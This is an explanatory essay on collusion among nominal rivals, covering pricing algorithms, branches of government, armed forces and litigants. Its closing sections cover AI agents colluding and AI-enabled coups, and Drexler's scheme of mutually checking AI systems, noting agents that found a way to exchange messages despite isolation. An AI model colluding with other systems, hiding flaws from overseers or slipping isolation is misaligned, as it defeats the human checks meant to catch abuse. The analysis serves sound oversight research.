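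In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The company paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

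Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when one agent had less information than the other, which they see as support for the theory behind this case. But the missing information was the competitor's past prices, which are often public. Agents that read rents from public listings could still respond to one another without sharing private data.

Competitors' use of the same pricing software doesn't by itself prove an antitrust violation. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the court found that the licences themselves did not restrain competition.

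California and New York have changed their laws to make such cases easier. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. The law forbids using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressing someone else to adopt the prices the method recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

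New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower but stricter. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses information from several landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it restricts free speech. Neither state's law clearly covers two firms that independently use separate agents and read each other's public prices.

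Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is treated as controlling its pricing algorithm much as it controls an employee, so it can't escape liability by blaming the software. But the firm must still have taken part in an agreement or a concerted practice, and British law has the same basic requirement. In its 2021 review of algorithms, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority described collusion by independent programs as a possible harm but had little evidence of it from real markets.

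American officials have also warned firms against using software they don't understand. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking a model how it will behave is also no substitute for testing it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead its user to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

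### What binding agreements would add

Most of these experiments gave the agents no way to make an agreement, and the auction let them make promises but not binding ones. The results therefore show how far prices can rise when agents mostly watch one another, which is only part of what easy coordination would allow. Copies of the same model clearly had little trouble finding a shared price. There is much less evidence on whether agents could enforce a deal, bring in newcomers or hide their messages from an investigator.

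The market with one model from each developer suggests how much might depend on enforcement. Its four firms earned a combined profit of about 0.34 a period, while a cartel would have earned 0.80. A binding agreement to charge the cartel price would therefore have gained them 0.47 in total and cost their customers 0.62. Those customers are currently protected because the four models start at different prices, react differently and can't rely on one another. Agents that could write and enforce a contract could coordinate despite their differences.

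## Separation of powers and the effect of political parties

Courts can punish firms for agreeing on prices, but they can't forbid the branches of a government from bargaining with one another. The branches will therefore restrain one another only if the people in office want them to.

### Madison's argument

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, tried to explain why they would. The essay defended the proposed constitution of the United States. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed to have written it, though the text itself points to Madison. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

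1. People in office want power, and nobody can count on their good character to restrain them.
2. Officers gain when their own office gains power and lose when it loses power.
3. Each office has legal means of resisting the others.
4. So officers who pursue their own ambitions will resist encroachment by other branches, which protects the public.

In Madison's words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

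The second premise depends on careful design of the government. If the president chose the senators or set their salaries, senators would gain more by pleasing him than by defending the Senate. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of the others. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon ends their dependence on whoever appointed them.

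Madison thought that the legislature would naturally be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, elected differently and connected as little as possible. He also wanted to strengthen the executive, but he doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He suggested some connection between the executive and the weaker chamber so that the chamber would defend the executive's rights, which meant that his scheme needed some of the rivals to cooperate.

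Madison's premises don't rule out a bargain between branches that harms citizens. Two branches can both gain power if they take it from citizens rather than from each other, so ambitious officers would welcome such a deal. For example, a president who wants to spy on his critics and a legislature that wants to reward its donors can each let the other go ahead. Madison's "double security", which divides power again between the states and the national government, makes these deals harder because more people have to agree.

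Madison relied more openly on the difficulty of agreement when he wrote about voters than when he wrote about rulers. In a large country with many interests and religious sects, he argued, a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose. Suppose a country has 101 equal groups, each owning one unit of wealth. Any 51 of them could vote to seize what the other 50 own and gain about 0.98 units each. If finding partners and settling terms costs each group 2 units, the seizure isn't worthwhile, but at a cost of 0.1 units it is. The victims could still offer one of the 51 a better deal, unless the 51 had already bound themselves to their agreement. Minorities in this example depend on the cost of coordination for protection. A constitution that kept every branch of government independent would not help them if the majority controlled all the branches.

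### Two bodies and one treasury

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) gives a formal account of how such checks work. Checks and balances protect voters by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy. Separation also helps voters get information out of officials, but it can hurt voters if the constitution is badly designed. An earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), traces the harm to a common-pool problem, in which several people draw on the same resource and each has too little reason to conserve it.

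In a simplified example with invented numbers, a single ruler can divert up to 100 a year from the treasury. The voters can only threaten to remove him, and a unit of money next year is worth 0.8 to him today. He can take 100 once and lose office, or take *r* every year and stay, which is worth *r* × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5*r* to him today. The voters therefore have to tolerate his taking 20 a year, because if they allowed him any less he would rather take the 100.

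Now suppose that an executive and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. If each takes *r* a year, either could instead take everything the other leaves, 100 − *r*, and lose office. Each holds back only if 5*r* is at least 100 − *r*, so *r* has to be about 16.7. The voters now lose 33 a year instead of 20, because they have to reward two officials for leaving the same money alone.

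A rule of joint consent changes this. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, use a simple version that they borrow from Persson and colleagues. The executive decides how much the politicians will take in total, and the legislature then decides who gets it. Each likes its own takings and dislikes the other's. If *b* measures how strongly, then

payoff = own share − *b* × the other's share.

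The legislature chooses last and keeps everything. The executive foresees this and sets the total at zero, because a total of 100 would give it a payoff of −100*b*. The voters lose no money, even though neither branch cares about the voters' money in this model.

A side agreement undoes the gain, because two sides that can bind themselves in advance can take 100 and share it. Their payoffs would total 100 × (1 − *b*), so both can profit whenever *b* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.2, an equal split is worth 40 to each. If *b* is more than 1, no split can satisfy both, and the check holds however easily they can bargain. Joint consent is therefore a rivalry-dependent check when the two sides only mildly dislike each other's gains, and a sturdier one when they dislike them intensely.

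A promise alone is risky for the executive, because the legislature can keep all of the 100 once the executive has approved it. With *b* at 0.2, the legislature faces the same kind of choice as a cartel member, between getting 100 once by cheating and 40 a year by sharing. At 5 percent interest, sharing is worth more than cheating as long as both sides have at least a 63 percent chance of still being in office for the next budget. Frequent changes of government can therefore prevent collusion even if voters never find out about it.

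Parliamentary systems are more exposed to collusion because the legislature chooses the government, so the two start out as allies. Persson and colleagues conclude that these systems need carefully designed appointment rules to prevent it.

### When one party controls both branches

Political parties make it easier for officials in different branches to coordinate. A party brings these officials together, gives them a common programme, and can punish disloyalty by withholding money or a nomination. It also outlasts its members, so a senator who expects to leave office next year may still keep a promise if the party will look after her afterwards. This weakens the protection that turnover would otherwise give.

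Party loyalty can also make a side agreement unnecessary. If a president's success helps his party's legislators keep their seats, and their success helps him, each benefits from the other's gains and *b* becomes negative. With *b* at −0.2, the executive gains 20 when the legislature keeps 100, so the executive approves the full amount without asking for a share.

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made the legal version of this argument in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). They rejected Madison's second premise because politicians advance through their parties, and so have little reason to defend their branch against a president from their own side. The branches compete when different parties hold them (*divided government*) and tend to cooperate when one party holds both. Levinson and Pildes drew on research by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who found that Congress gives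 the executive less discretion under divided government.

The best-known investigations of American presidents fit the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each case Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. The House of Representatives has also impeached Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and, twice, Donald Trump, each time when the president's opponents held the majority.

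Famous scandals are a weak sample, though. An opposition party has good reason to publicise its investigations, but when a majority quietly talks its own president out of something, there are no hearings to count. There are also clear exceptions. In 1937 a Senate dominated by Democrats blocked Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court. In 1952 the Court ended Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, although his party controlled Congress and every justice had been appointed by Truman or Roosevelt.

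New America anticipates the objection that courts can check a president too, as the steel case illustrates. Judges with permanent tenure have less to fear from a party than legislators do, as Madison expected. But a party that stays in power long enough can fill the courts with people who share its views, and they may rule in its favour without any bargain.

Divided government may not be enough either. Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, points out that it has become more common while presidents' power has continued to outgrow Congress's. If party rivalry worked as well as Levinson and Pildes suggest, Congress should have regained some power. Elinson looks instead to factions within parties, which can oppose a president of their own party, as conservative Democrats opposed Roosevelt.

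Factions within the opposition party can also help a president. *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) describes how disagreements among House Democrats delayed an impeachment inquiry against Trump for many months and limited the charges. A legislature can resist a president only if enough of its members agree to do so. Making agreement easier would therefore help both an opposition party stay united and a president's allies shield him.

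Even strong parties haven't made agreement easy. According to *Nonparty Government*, majority parties in Congress often fail to pass what they have promised. When they succeed, it is rarely on party-line votes, and they usually win over part of the minority, often including some of its leaders. Supermajority rules and the many points where opponents can block a bill still restrain parties, even though parties are much more cohesive than they used to be.

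Voters can also punish a president directly. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) compares a president who can act alone, one who needs Congress's assent and one who can choose whether to ask for it. In the paper's model, voters use elections to guard against biased politicians, but rely less on this crude safeguard when the government has internal checks. That is sensible if the checks work, but voters who still trust them after the branches have quietly stopped opposing each other may be too lenient with both.

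### Why voters sometimes remove the checks

Voters have sometimes voted to weaken checks that seem to protect them. Forteza and Pereyra report that 72 percent of voters in Venezuela supported a 1999 reform that transferred legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Similar reforms won 64 percent of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, proposes that voters may remove checks on a president to make him harder for a rich elite to bribe. Checks reduce what a president can take for himself, and a president with less money of his own will accept a smaller bribe. Poor voters may prefer a president who steals from them, but whom the elite can't buy, to one who looks honest and works for the elite.

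Suppose a reform would give voters 50 and cost the elite 40, so the elite will pay up to 40 to block it. With checks in place, the president takes nothing from the treasury and would block the reform for a bribe worth 10. Without checks, he takes 20 of the voters' money and, being richer, would want a bribe of at least 60. The elite can therefore bribe him only if the checks exist. Voters get nothing with checks, because the reform is blocked, and 50 − 20 = 30 without them.

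But bribes usually lose value. If only a share *k* of the elite's money reaches the president, as with the builder and the inspector, the elite's best offer is worth 40*k* to him. If *k* is 0.2, he refuses because the offer is worth only 8, and the voters get the full 50 by keeping the checks. Once *k* passes 0.25, the elite can bribe him successfully, and the voters do better to let him steal. In this example, voters turn against the checks on the president when side agreements between a president and an elite waste less money, although the checks work exactly as before.

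Forteza and Pereyra think this explanation fits left-wing presidents who confronted the rich better than it fits the popular presidents of the 1990s whose market reforms had the elite's support. They put more weight on gridlock. In their main model, the legislature always prefers the status quo, and only the politicians know whether the country needs a reform. Voters lose 1 if the policy is wrong for the circumstances. They also lose, say, 0.3 to theft if they give the president special powers.

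If voters trust the president to propose reform only when the country needs it, they should accept his proposal, because losing 0.3 is better than losing 1. But a president who likes reform, or the money that comes with special powers, might propose it whether or not the country needs it, and then voters learn nothing from his proposal. Let *q* be the voters' estimate of the chance that the country needs reform. On average, they lose *q* if they keep the checks and (1 − *q*) + 0.3 if they remove them. They should therefore remove the checks if *q* is above 0.65, even though they will then certainly lose money to theft and may get a reform they didn't need.

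Both explanations depend on voters judging their own interests well, and the Latin American cases don't settle which is right. But if gridlock was the main reason, rivals' failure to cooperate endangered the check. Voters would have had less reason to hand all power to the president if the branches had been able to agree quickly on necessary reforms.

### Rival armed forces

Many rulers apply Madison's principle to soldiers. They keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command, so that no single commander can take the capital unopposed. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. It mainly protects the ruler, and it benefits the public only if the ruler is better than whoever would replace him.

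Counterbalancing clearly depends on rivalry. An army general and the commander of the guard could both gain by removing the ruler and sharing power, but whichever of them had more troops afterward could get rid of the other. A binding agreement to share power would remove that risk and leave the ruler with no protection.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin studied how well counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, which she attributes partly to the incentives separate forces have to resist a coup. But regular soldiers resent a new rival, and that resentment can provoke the coup the ruler feared. When one force resists another, a coup that might have ended in a day can also become a civil war.

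Rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to create a rival force, so it is hard to tell how much of the later trouble the force caused. The finding that coups fail more often under counterbalancing is easier to accept, because this bias should make counterbalancing look worse than it is.

### Officials who act through AI agents

There is almost no direct evidence about AI agents acting for rival branches of government. The pricing experiments come closest, but their sellers were all pursuing profit, which they could easily share, whereas a president and an opposition leader can't share a win in the next election.

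An agent working for a legislative committee and one working for a ministry could trade thousands of small favours that human staff would never have time to arrange, such as a gentler hearing in return for a road in a marginal district. They could also check that each side had delivered. In the treasury example, such agents would help the executive and the legislature enforce a split, but they wouldn't change *b*. Officials who lose more from their opponents' gains than they could win for themselves would still have nothing to agree on. The danger would be greatest where officials only mildly dislike each other's gains and have held back from making deals because they couldn't trust each other.

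Agents may also weaken Madison's second premise, because an AI agent has no career that depends on the office, as an official does. It has only the goals its developer and user gave it. If the president's staff could choose or configure the legislature's agents, they would gain the kind of influence that Madison wanted to prevent by limiting each branch's control over the others' appointments and pay. Even if each branch chose its own agents, both might choose copies of the same model, and those copies could overlook the same abuse without communicating.

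Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government, and these people could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so their argument is a forecast.

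Such a leader no longer needs his rivals' agreement, so he doesn't collude with them. Laws against side agreements wouldn't stop him, and neither would keeping coordination difficult.

Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, any of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If perfectly obedient AI systems replace 90 of the officials, that chance rises to 35 percent. If 100 copies of one model replace all the officials, and the copies always decide alike with a 10 percent chance of refusing, it rises to 90 percent.

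Developers could train the model to refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, but to match the 100 officials in this example, it would have to refuse about 99.997 percent of the time. The rate it needs is probably lower, because officials watch one another and often obey or refuse together, which makes them a weaker check than the calculation assumes.

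## Opposing sides in court

The two parties to a lawsuit usually want opposite results, whereas branches of government often want the same thing. If a court orders a builder to pay an owner, the owner gains what the builder loses. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries use *adversarial procedure*, which relies on this conflict to find out what happened. In the *inquisitorial* systems usual in continental Europe, Latin America and Japan, the judge takes an active part in gathering evidence.

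Inquisitorial courts have lawyers too, so they differ from adversarial courts in degree. But an inquisitorial judge owes loyalty to society as a whole, while an adversarial lawyer has a duty to find whatever helps the client and discredit whatever doesn't.

### Why opponents reveal evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a judge can sometimes get all the relevant information without competition between the interested parties, and that in other cases, contrary to a common belief, competition isn't enough to bring it all out.

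Suppose a badly built wall will cost 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to repair, all equally likely, and the owner has an engineer's report that gives the true figure. She can hide the report but can't forge one. A naive judge who sees no report awards the average, 60, so the owner hides any report that says 20 or 40. A sceptical judge reasons that an owner with a report of 80 or 100 would have shown it, so a hidden report must say 60 or less, which averages 40. But then an owner with a report of 60 would show it too, which lowers the average to 30, so an owner with a report of 40 would also show it. The sceptical judge therefore awards 20 to an owner who shows nothing, and learns the true cost from one biased party.

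To reason this way, the judge has to know that the report exists and which way the owner would like to mislead the court. If the builder also has a copy, the judge needs to know much less. The builder gains by producing the report when the judge's guess is too high, and the owner gains by producing it when the guess is too low. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can replace a judge's knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, competition generally isn't enough when the judge is naive or poorly informed. For example, if the report also shows that the wall stands on a public footpath, the owner and the builder may both prefer to leave that page out.

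### Two advocates or one investigator

Someone has to look for evidence before anyone can reveal it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that two advocates, each rewarded for winning, can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator.

In this example with invented numbers, there may be evidence for the owner and evidence for the builder. Looking for either kind takes effort valued at 10 and succeeds half the time. If only one kind turns up, the judge rules for that side. If both or neither turn up, the judge splits the money. Nobody can see how hard anyone has looked, so pay can depend only on the ruling.

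An investigator who does nothing always produces a split, so any reward for effort, *w*, has to be paid when one side wins. An investigator who makes one search produces a winner half the time and expects 0.5*w* − 10. With both searches, the chance of finding exactly one kind of evidence is also a half, so the investigator expects 0.5*w* − 20. However large *w* is, the second search costs 10 and doesn't raise the expected reward. An investigator who did find both kinds of evidence would want to hide one of them to collect *w*.

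Now suppose two advocates do the work, and each earns 40 for winning and nothing otherwise. An advocate can win only by searching, and wins if the search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Searching therefore earns 10 on average, just enough to cover the effort. The court gets both searches for 20 on average, whereas no payment could have persuaded the investigator to do both.

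The result depends on tying pay to the ruling. If the court could instead pay 20 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches for the same average cost. The case for advocates is therefore stronger when people can judge an investigator's work only by its outcome.

The advocates in this example also have a reason to collude, even though their clients don't. If they agree that only one will search and that both will share the pay, they expect to make 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 between them instead of nothing. The court then loses half its evidence, because the two advocates act like the single investigator.

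Other models are less favourable to adversarial procedure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared a court that hears the most favourable evidence each side can find with an ideal inquisitor who averages an unbiased sample. Neither system was better overall, because the parties know more but the inquisitor is neutral. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. However, each side can spend only what it can afford on investigation, so a system where the state controls that spending may still be better.

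### Mr Right and Mr Wrong

Block and colleagues (2000) compared the adversarial and inquisitorial systems in a laboratory experiment, which Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) summarise. A referee had to decide between "Mr Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr Wrong", who knew something that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the decision, and the two parties controlled how the facts came out. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses.

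The inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr Wrong knew about the damaging fact, but the adversarial version did better when Mr Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding. An opponent seems to be a good check only on secrets he already partly suspects.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that adversarial referees were more inclined than inquisitorial referees to divide the money equally when the decisive fact never came out. According to Guerra and colleagues, inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases.

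Guerra and colleagues ran an experiment on the cost of going to court. In their model, each party spends money on the case and the higher spender wins, but the party in the right gets a head start. A larger head start represents a judge who does more of the investigating. If the damages are 100 and the head start is *h*, the two sides together should spend 100 − *h* on average. They would spend 40 with a head start of 60, but 100 with no head start, which is the whole amount in dispute. With no head start, a plaintiff with a good case would also lose half the time.

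People in the laboratory also spent less when the head start was larger. Careful defendants won more often, and fewer cases settled. The experiment is better evidence about spending than about judges' accuracy, because the rules guaranteed that the judge's influence favoured the right side.

### What the two sides could agree on

Even if the owner and the builder could make secret agreements for free, they would have no reason to agree to deceive the judge about the sum in dispute, because whatever one gained the other would lose. If hiding the engineer's report saved the builder 40, it would cost the owner 40. This part of the check would therefore survive.

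The two sides could still save the cost of a trial by settling. In Guerra and colleagues' model with a head start of 60, a careless defendant expects a trial to cost him a total of 100, and the plaintiff expects to net 60. Both would prefer any settlement between 60 and 100 to a trial, and it need not harm anyone outside the case.

Opposing parties gain from colluding when somebody who isn't in court bears the loss. Both parties may want a ruling that binds other people, or their lawyers may make a deal that the clients would have refused.

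### Lawsuits between friends

In 1846 the state of Maine granted William and Daniel Moor the sole right to navigate the Penobscot River. The shareholders of a local canal and railway company claimed they could use the river too. In August 1848 one of them, John Veazie, signed over 250 shares to Nathaniel Lord for $6,000 and promised him that shareholders had a right to use the river. A month later Lord sued Veazie over that promise.

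The two men agreed on the facts, asked the judge to enter a formal ruling for Veazie without deciding the question, and took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. The problem, according to the Court's decision in *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), was that both men wanted the shareholders' rights upheld, so Lord was presumably hoping to lose. The people whom a ruling for Veazie would have harmed knew nothing about the case until it had reached the Supreme Court, although at least one of them lived in the same town as Lord. Wyman Moor, who was already in a Maine court against Veazie over the river, found out and objected, pointing out that Lord was the son-in-law of Veazie's father.

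The court declared the judgment void and called the whole proceeding a contempt of court. It did not object to opponents being friendly. People with a real dispute may admit facts they know to be true and skip formalities to save money, and courts encourage this.

In a later case, during the Second World War, a tenant called Roach sued his landlord for charging more than the legal maximum rent, and the landlord replied that the national price control law was unconstitutional. The federal government joined the case to defend the law, but the trial judge agreed with the landlord. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1943) describes how the landlord had arranged the suit. Roach sued under a false name at the landlord's request and never met his lawyer, whom the landlord's lawyer had found. He learned from a newspaper how much money he was suing for, and his lawyer filed no brief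 in the trial court.

The Supreme Court threw the case out because the landlord had controlled the tenant's side as well as his own, so the case lacked the "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights" that courts depend on. The Court did this even though the government had argued for the law and had not claimed that either party lied about the facts.

Both schemes failed because somebody exposed them. Moor exposed one to protect his own claim, and the government exposed the other using a sworn statement from Roach himself. A collusive suit that no outsider noticed would look like any other case in the records.

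### Lawyers who need each other

In a *class action*, a lawyer sues on behalf of many people whose claims are too small to bring separately. Suppose a trial would cost a company 50 million on average, with 10 million going to the lawyer and 40 million to the customers. The lawyer would have to spend 6 million preparing for it. If the company instead settles by paying the customers 5 million and the lawyer 7 million, the lawyer makes 3 million more than she would from a trial, and the company saves 38 million. The customers get 35 million less, but each loses so little that few will complain.

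American federal courts have to approve class-action settlements. But by then the lawyers on both sides want the settlement to go through, so neither side is likely to point out its faults to the judge. In *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), customers objected, and an appeals court overturned the approval of a settlement that would have given up to $800,000 to the customers' lawyers, $100,000 to non-profit organisations and no money to the customers.

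Criminal defence lawyers can face a similar temptation. In *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967), Abraham Blumberg studied a court in a large American city. He argued that the lawyers who regularly worked there depended on good relations with its prosecutors, judges and clerks, because they would have to keep working with them after each client had gone. Those officials wanted to clear cases quickly. More than half of the defendants he surveyed who had pleaded guilty said their own lawyer had been the first to suggest it. Advice to plead guilty is often good, so the figure doesn't show how many of them were betrayed.

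But lawyers' familiarity with each other can also help their clients. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) gives the example of two people who disagree over how to divide $100. Each can disclose all of their evidence or hide the unfavourable part. If both disclose everything, the judge gives them $50 each. If both hide evidence, each spends $15 forcing the other to disclose some of it, and the judge still divides the money equally, so each ends up with $35. If only one hides evidence, that person gets $70, while the other gets $30 but has spent $15, which leaves $15.

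This is a prisoner's dilemma, since Able and Baker each do better by hiding evidence, whatever the other does. But here the outsider, the judge, wants them to cooperate, because the judge sees all the evidence only if they are open with each other.

Opposing litigants may never meet again, so they have little reason to trust each other, but their lawyers have reputations to protect. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that a client can make a believable promise to cooperate by hiring a lawyer known for openness, provided the client can switch to a tougher lawyer if the opponent hires an aggressive one. They found this kind of cooperation among some leading divorce lawyers in California, while big-city commercial lawyers had a reputation for becoming more aggressive.

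Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, had people choose "lawyers" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One lawyer always cooperated, one always fought, and a third mixed the two as the client chose. Two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each, and two fighters earned them $3 each. When a fighter faced a cooperator, the fighter's client earned $7 and the cooperator's client earned $1. People chose cooperative lawyers significantly more often when they could change their minds after seeing that their opponent had hired an uncooperative one.

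The lawyers in that experiment were fixed rules with no interests of their own, so it couldn't test the danger that worried Gilson and Mnookin most. Real lawyers may collude to prolong a fight because they earn more from it, or a client may persuade a cooperative lawyer to turn on the other side. Hiring a lawyer may itself be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side hires one mainly to exploit the other or to avoid being exploited. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1993) looked for this pattern in New Jersey wage disputes, and Gilson and Mnookin list it among the studies said to show it.

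### AI agents on both sides

The people in these experiments were not using AI agents, so what such agents would do to the courts is largely conjecture.

Both sides may rely on the same model. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of contract in one case in ten. If the other side uses a different model with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes, both will misread the contract in only one case in a hundred. If both sides use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, both will misread the contract in one case in ten, and the judge will hear two lawyers agree on something false. Opposing instructions might reduce the problem, since a model looking for flaws in an argument may find a mistake it missed when writing one. Copies of Kimi K2 with selfish instructions exploited cooperative copies, so there is no reason to assume that copies would go easy on each other in court.

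Conflict-of-interest rules generally stop a law firm from representing both sides of a lawsuit, partly because the firm would learn both sides' secrets. An AI company whose agents worked for both sides might hold those secrets too. It is unclear whether the rules should treat the company like a law firm or like the publisher of a law book that both sides have read. The comparison with a publisher is weaker if the company can see the parties' files, and it fails if the company cares who wins.

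AI agents might also make settlements much cheaper. In Gilson and Mnookin's example, Able and Baker waste $30 of the $100 by fighting, and agents that could guarantee full disclosure would save that money. An AI agent has no courthouse career to protect, so it would not face the pressure Blumberg described unless the court chose it. As in other bargaining, though, two clients who each choose a stubborn negotiator could still end up at trial.

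Some settlements are profitable because they keep other people ignorant. If a faulty heater injured ten customers, each with a claim worth 50, and a public trial would cost the manufacturer another 1,000 in lost sales, the manufacturer could pay each customer 100 to settle and keep quiet. It would then pay 1,000 instead of 1,500, the injured customers would get twice what their claims are worth, and other people would go on buying the heater. Such a deal is now hard to complete because all ten customers have to sign. Once nine have agreed, the last can demand most of the 1,000 that silence is worth. Agents that could bind all ten at once would solve that problem, but later buyers would be worse off.

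The public loses something even when a settlement is honest. Macklin's *Promoting Settlement, Foregoing the Facts* points out that when judges establish the facts of a case, they also provide a basis for interpreting statutes and developing the common law, and give the public a source of tested facts. The parties pay for these benefits but receive only a small part of them, so they have little reason to consider them when deciding whether to settle.

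Many cases go to trial because the two sides disagree about who is likely to win. If their AI agents make the same forecast, that reason disappears, even if the law is unclear and the forecast is even odds. The parties would then split the difference, and the law would stay unclear for the next people with the same dispute. An insurer with thousands of similar cases might still want a ruling, but it could settle the cases it expected to lose and take only its strongest to trial. Marc Galanter described this advantage of frequent litigants in 1974.

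A shortage of rulings would also make collusive suits more tempting, and AI agents could make them harder to recognise. Roach's lawyer didn't file a brief, which made the case look suspicious. Two agents working for the same landlord could produce hundreds of pages of convincing argument against each other while avoiding the one point that might defeat the landlord. But people whose rights are at risk could use agents to spot these suits. Wyman Moor objected 15 months after Lord's suit began, and an agent that read every new court filing might have alerted him the day it was filed.

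## AI systems set to check one another

Some researchers hope to manage advanced AI the way courts manage litigation, by giving each system an opponent. People may soon be unable to judge whether a very capable AI system's answer is sound, but a second system of similar ability might find and point out the flaws. This protects the people who rely on the answer only if the second system doesn't help to hide the flaws.

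### Answers from systems nobody trusts

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use superintelligent systems, which far outperform people, without having to trust any of them. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and traced it to a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. Drexler thinks designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems, contrary to a common view that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. The table lists his six conditions and the design feature that goes with each.

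| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design feature |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several different systems propose answers |
| Plans that work if only some take part | Plans that fail unless everyone takes part | Different critics check each answer, and any one can expose a flaw |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
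| Free communication | Few channels | Designers decide which systems can exchange information |
| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions that others can't easily see | Systems keep no memory between tasks |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Gaps in that knowledge | Each system gets only the information its task needs |

Stigler would have recognised most of this list. Suppose three systems each design a bridge, and ten others look for faults. If the systems have no memory of earlier tasks, a designer can't reward a critic for past silence or punish one that spoke up. Cartel members kept to a high price to protect future profits, but a system that makes only one decision has no such reason to collude.

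The proposal relies heavily on any one critic being able to expose a deception. If each of the ten has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden fault, all ten will fail to expose it less than 3 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly objects to 5 percent of good designs, again independently, about 40 percent of good designs will draw at least one objection. Somebody still has to work out which objections are right.

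Drexler describes what he calls an agency architecture, in which AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose between the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan while separate systems monitor them and report to people.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind resist collusion, so an example of two systems colluding doesn't refute him. A developer also needs to know whether her own arrangement is one of them. Drexler expects developers to adopt many of these features anyway, because they make answers more reliable. That seems optimistic for agents, which are often more useful when they remember earlier work and talk to one another. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages.

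### A constitution for AI systems

Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a book about cooperation between people and AI systems, bases a similar hope on the US Constitution. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, argues that the framers were trying to avoid tyranny rather than design an ideal government. They gave officials as little power as their jobs required, set institutions against one another and accepted that government would be slower as a result. The chapter recommends a similar framework for AI, with many systems pursuing different goals and holding one another in check. One small system among many would have reason to uphold the framework, because it would depend on the others to achieve its goals.

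Peter McCluskey replied that the Constitution works only because politicians are limited in how well they can collude. He expects AI systems to have better tools for cooperation than people do, and so to cooperate more with one another than with people. They might then deal fairly among themselves while governing people without any check. He compares people to cats, which have trained humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. Humans also cooperate to spay cats, and cats cannot take part in that decision.

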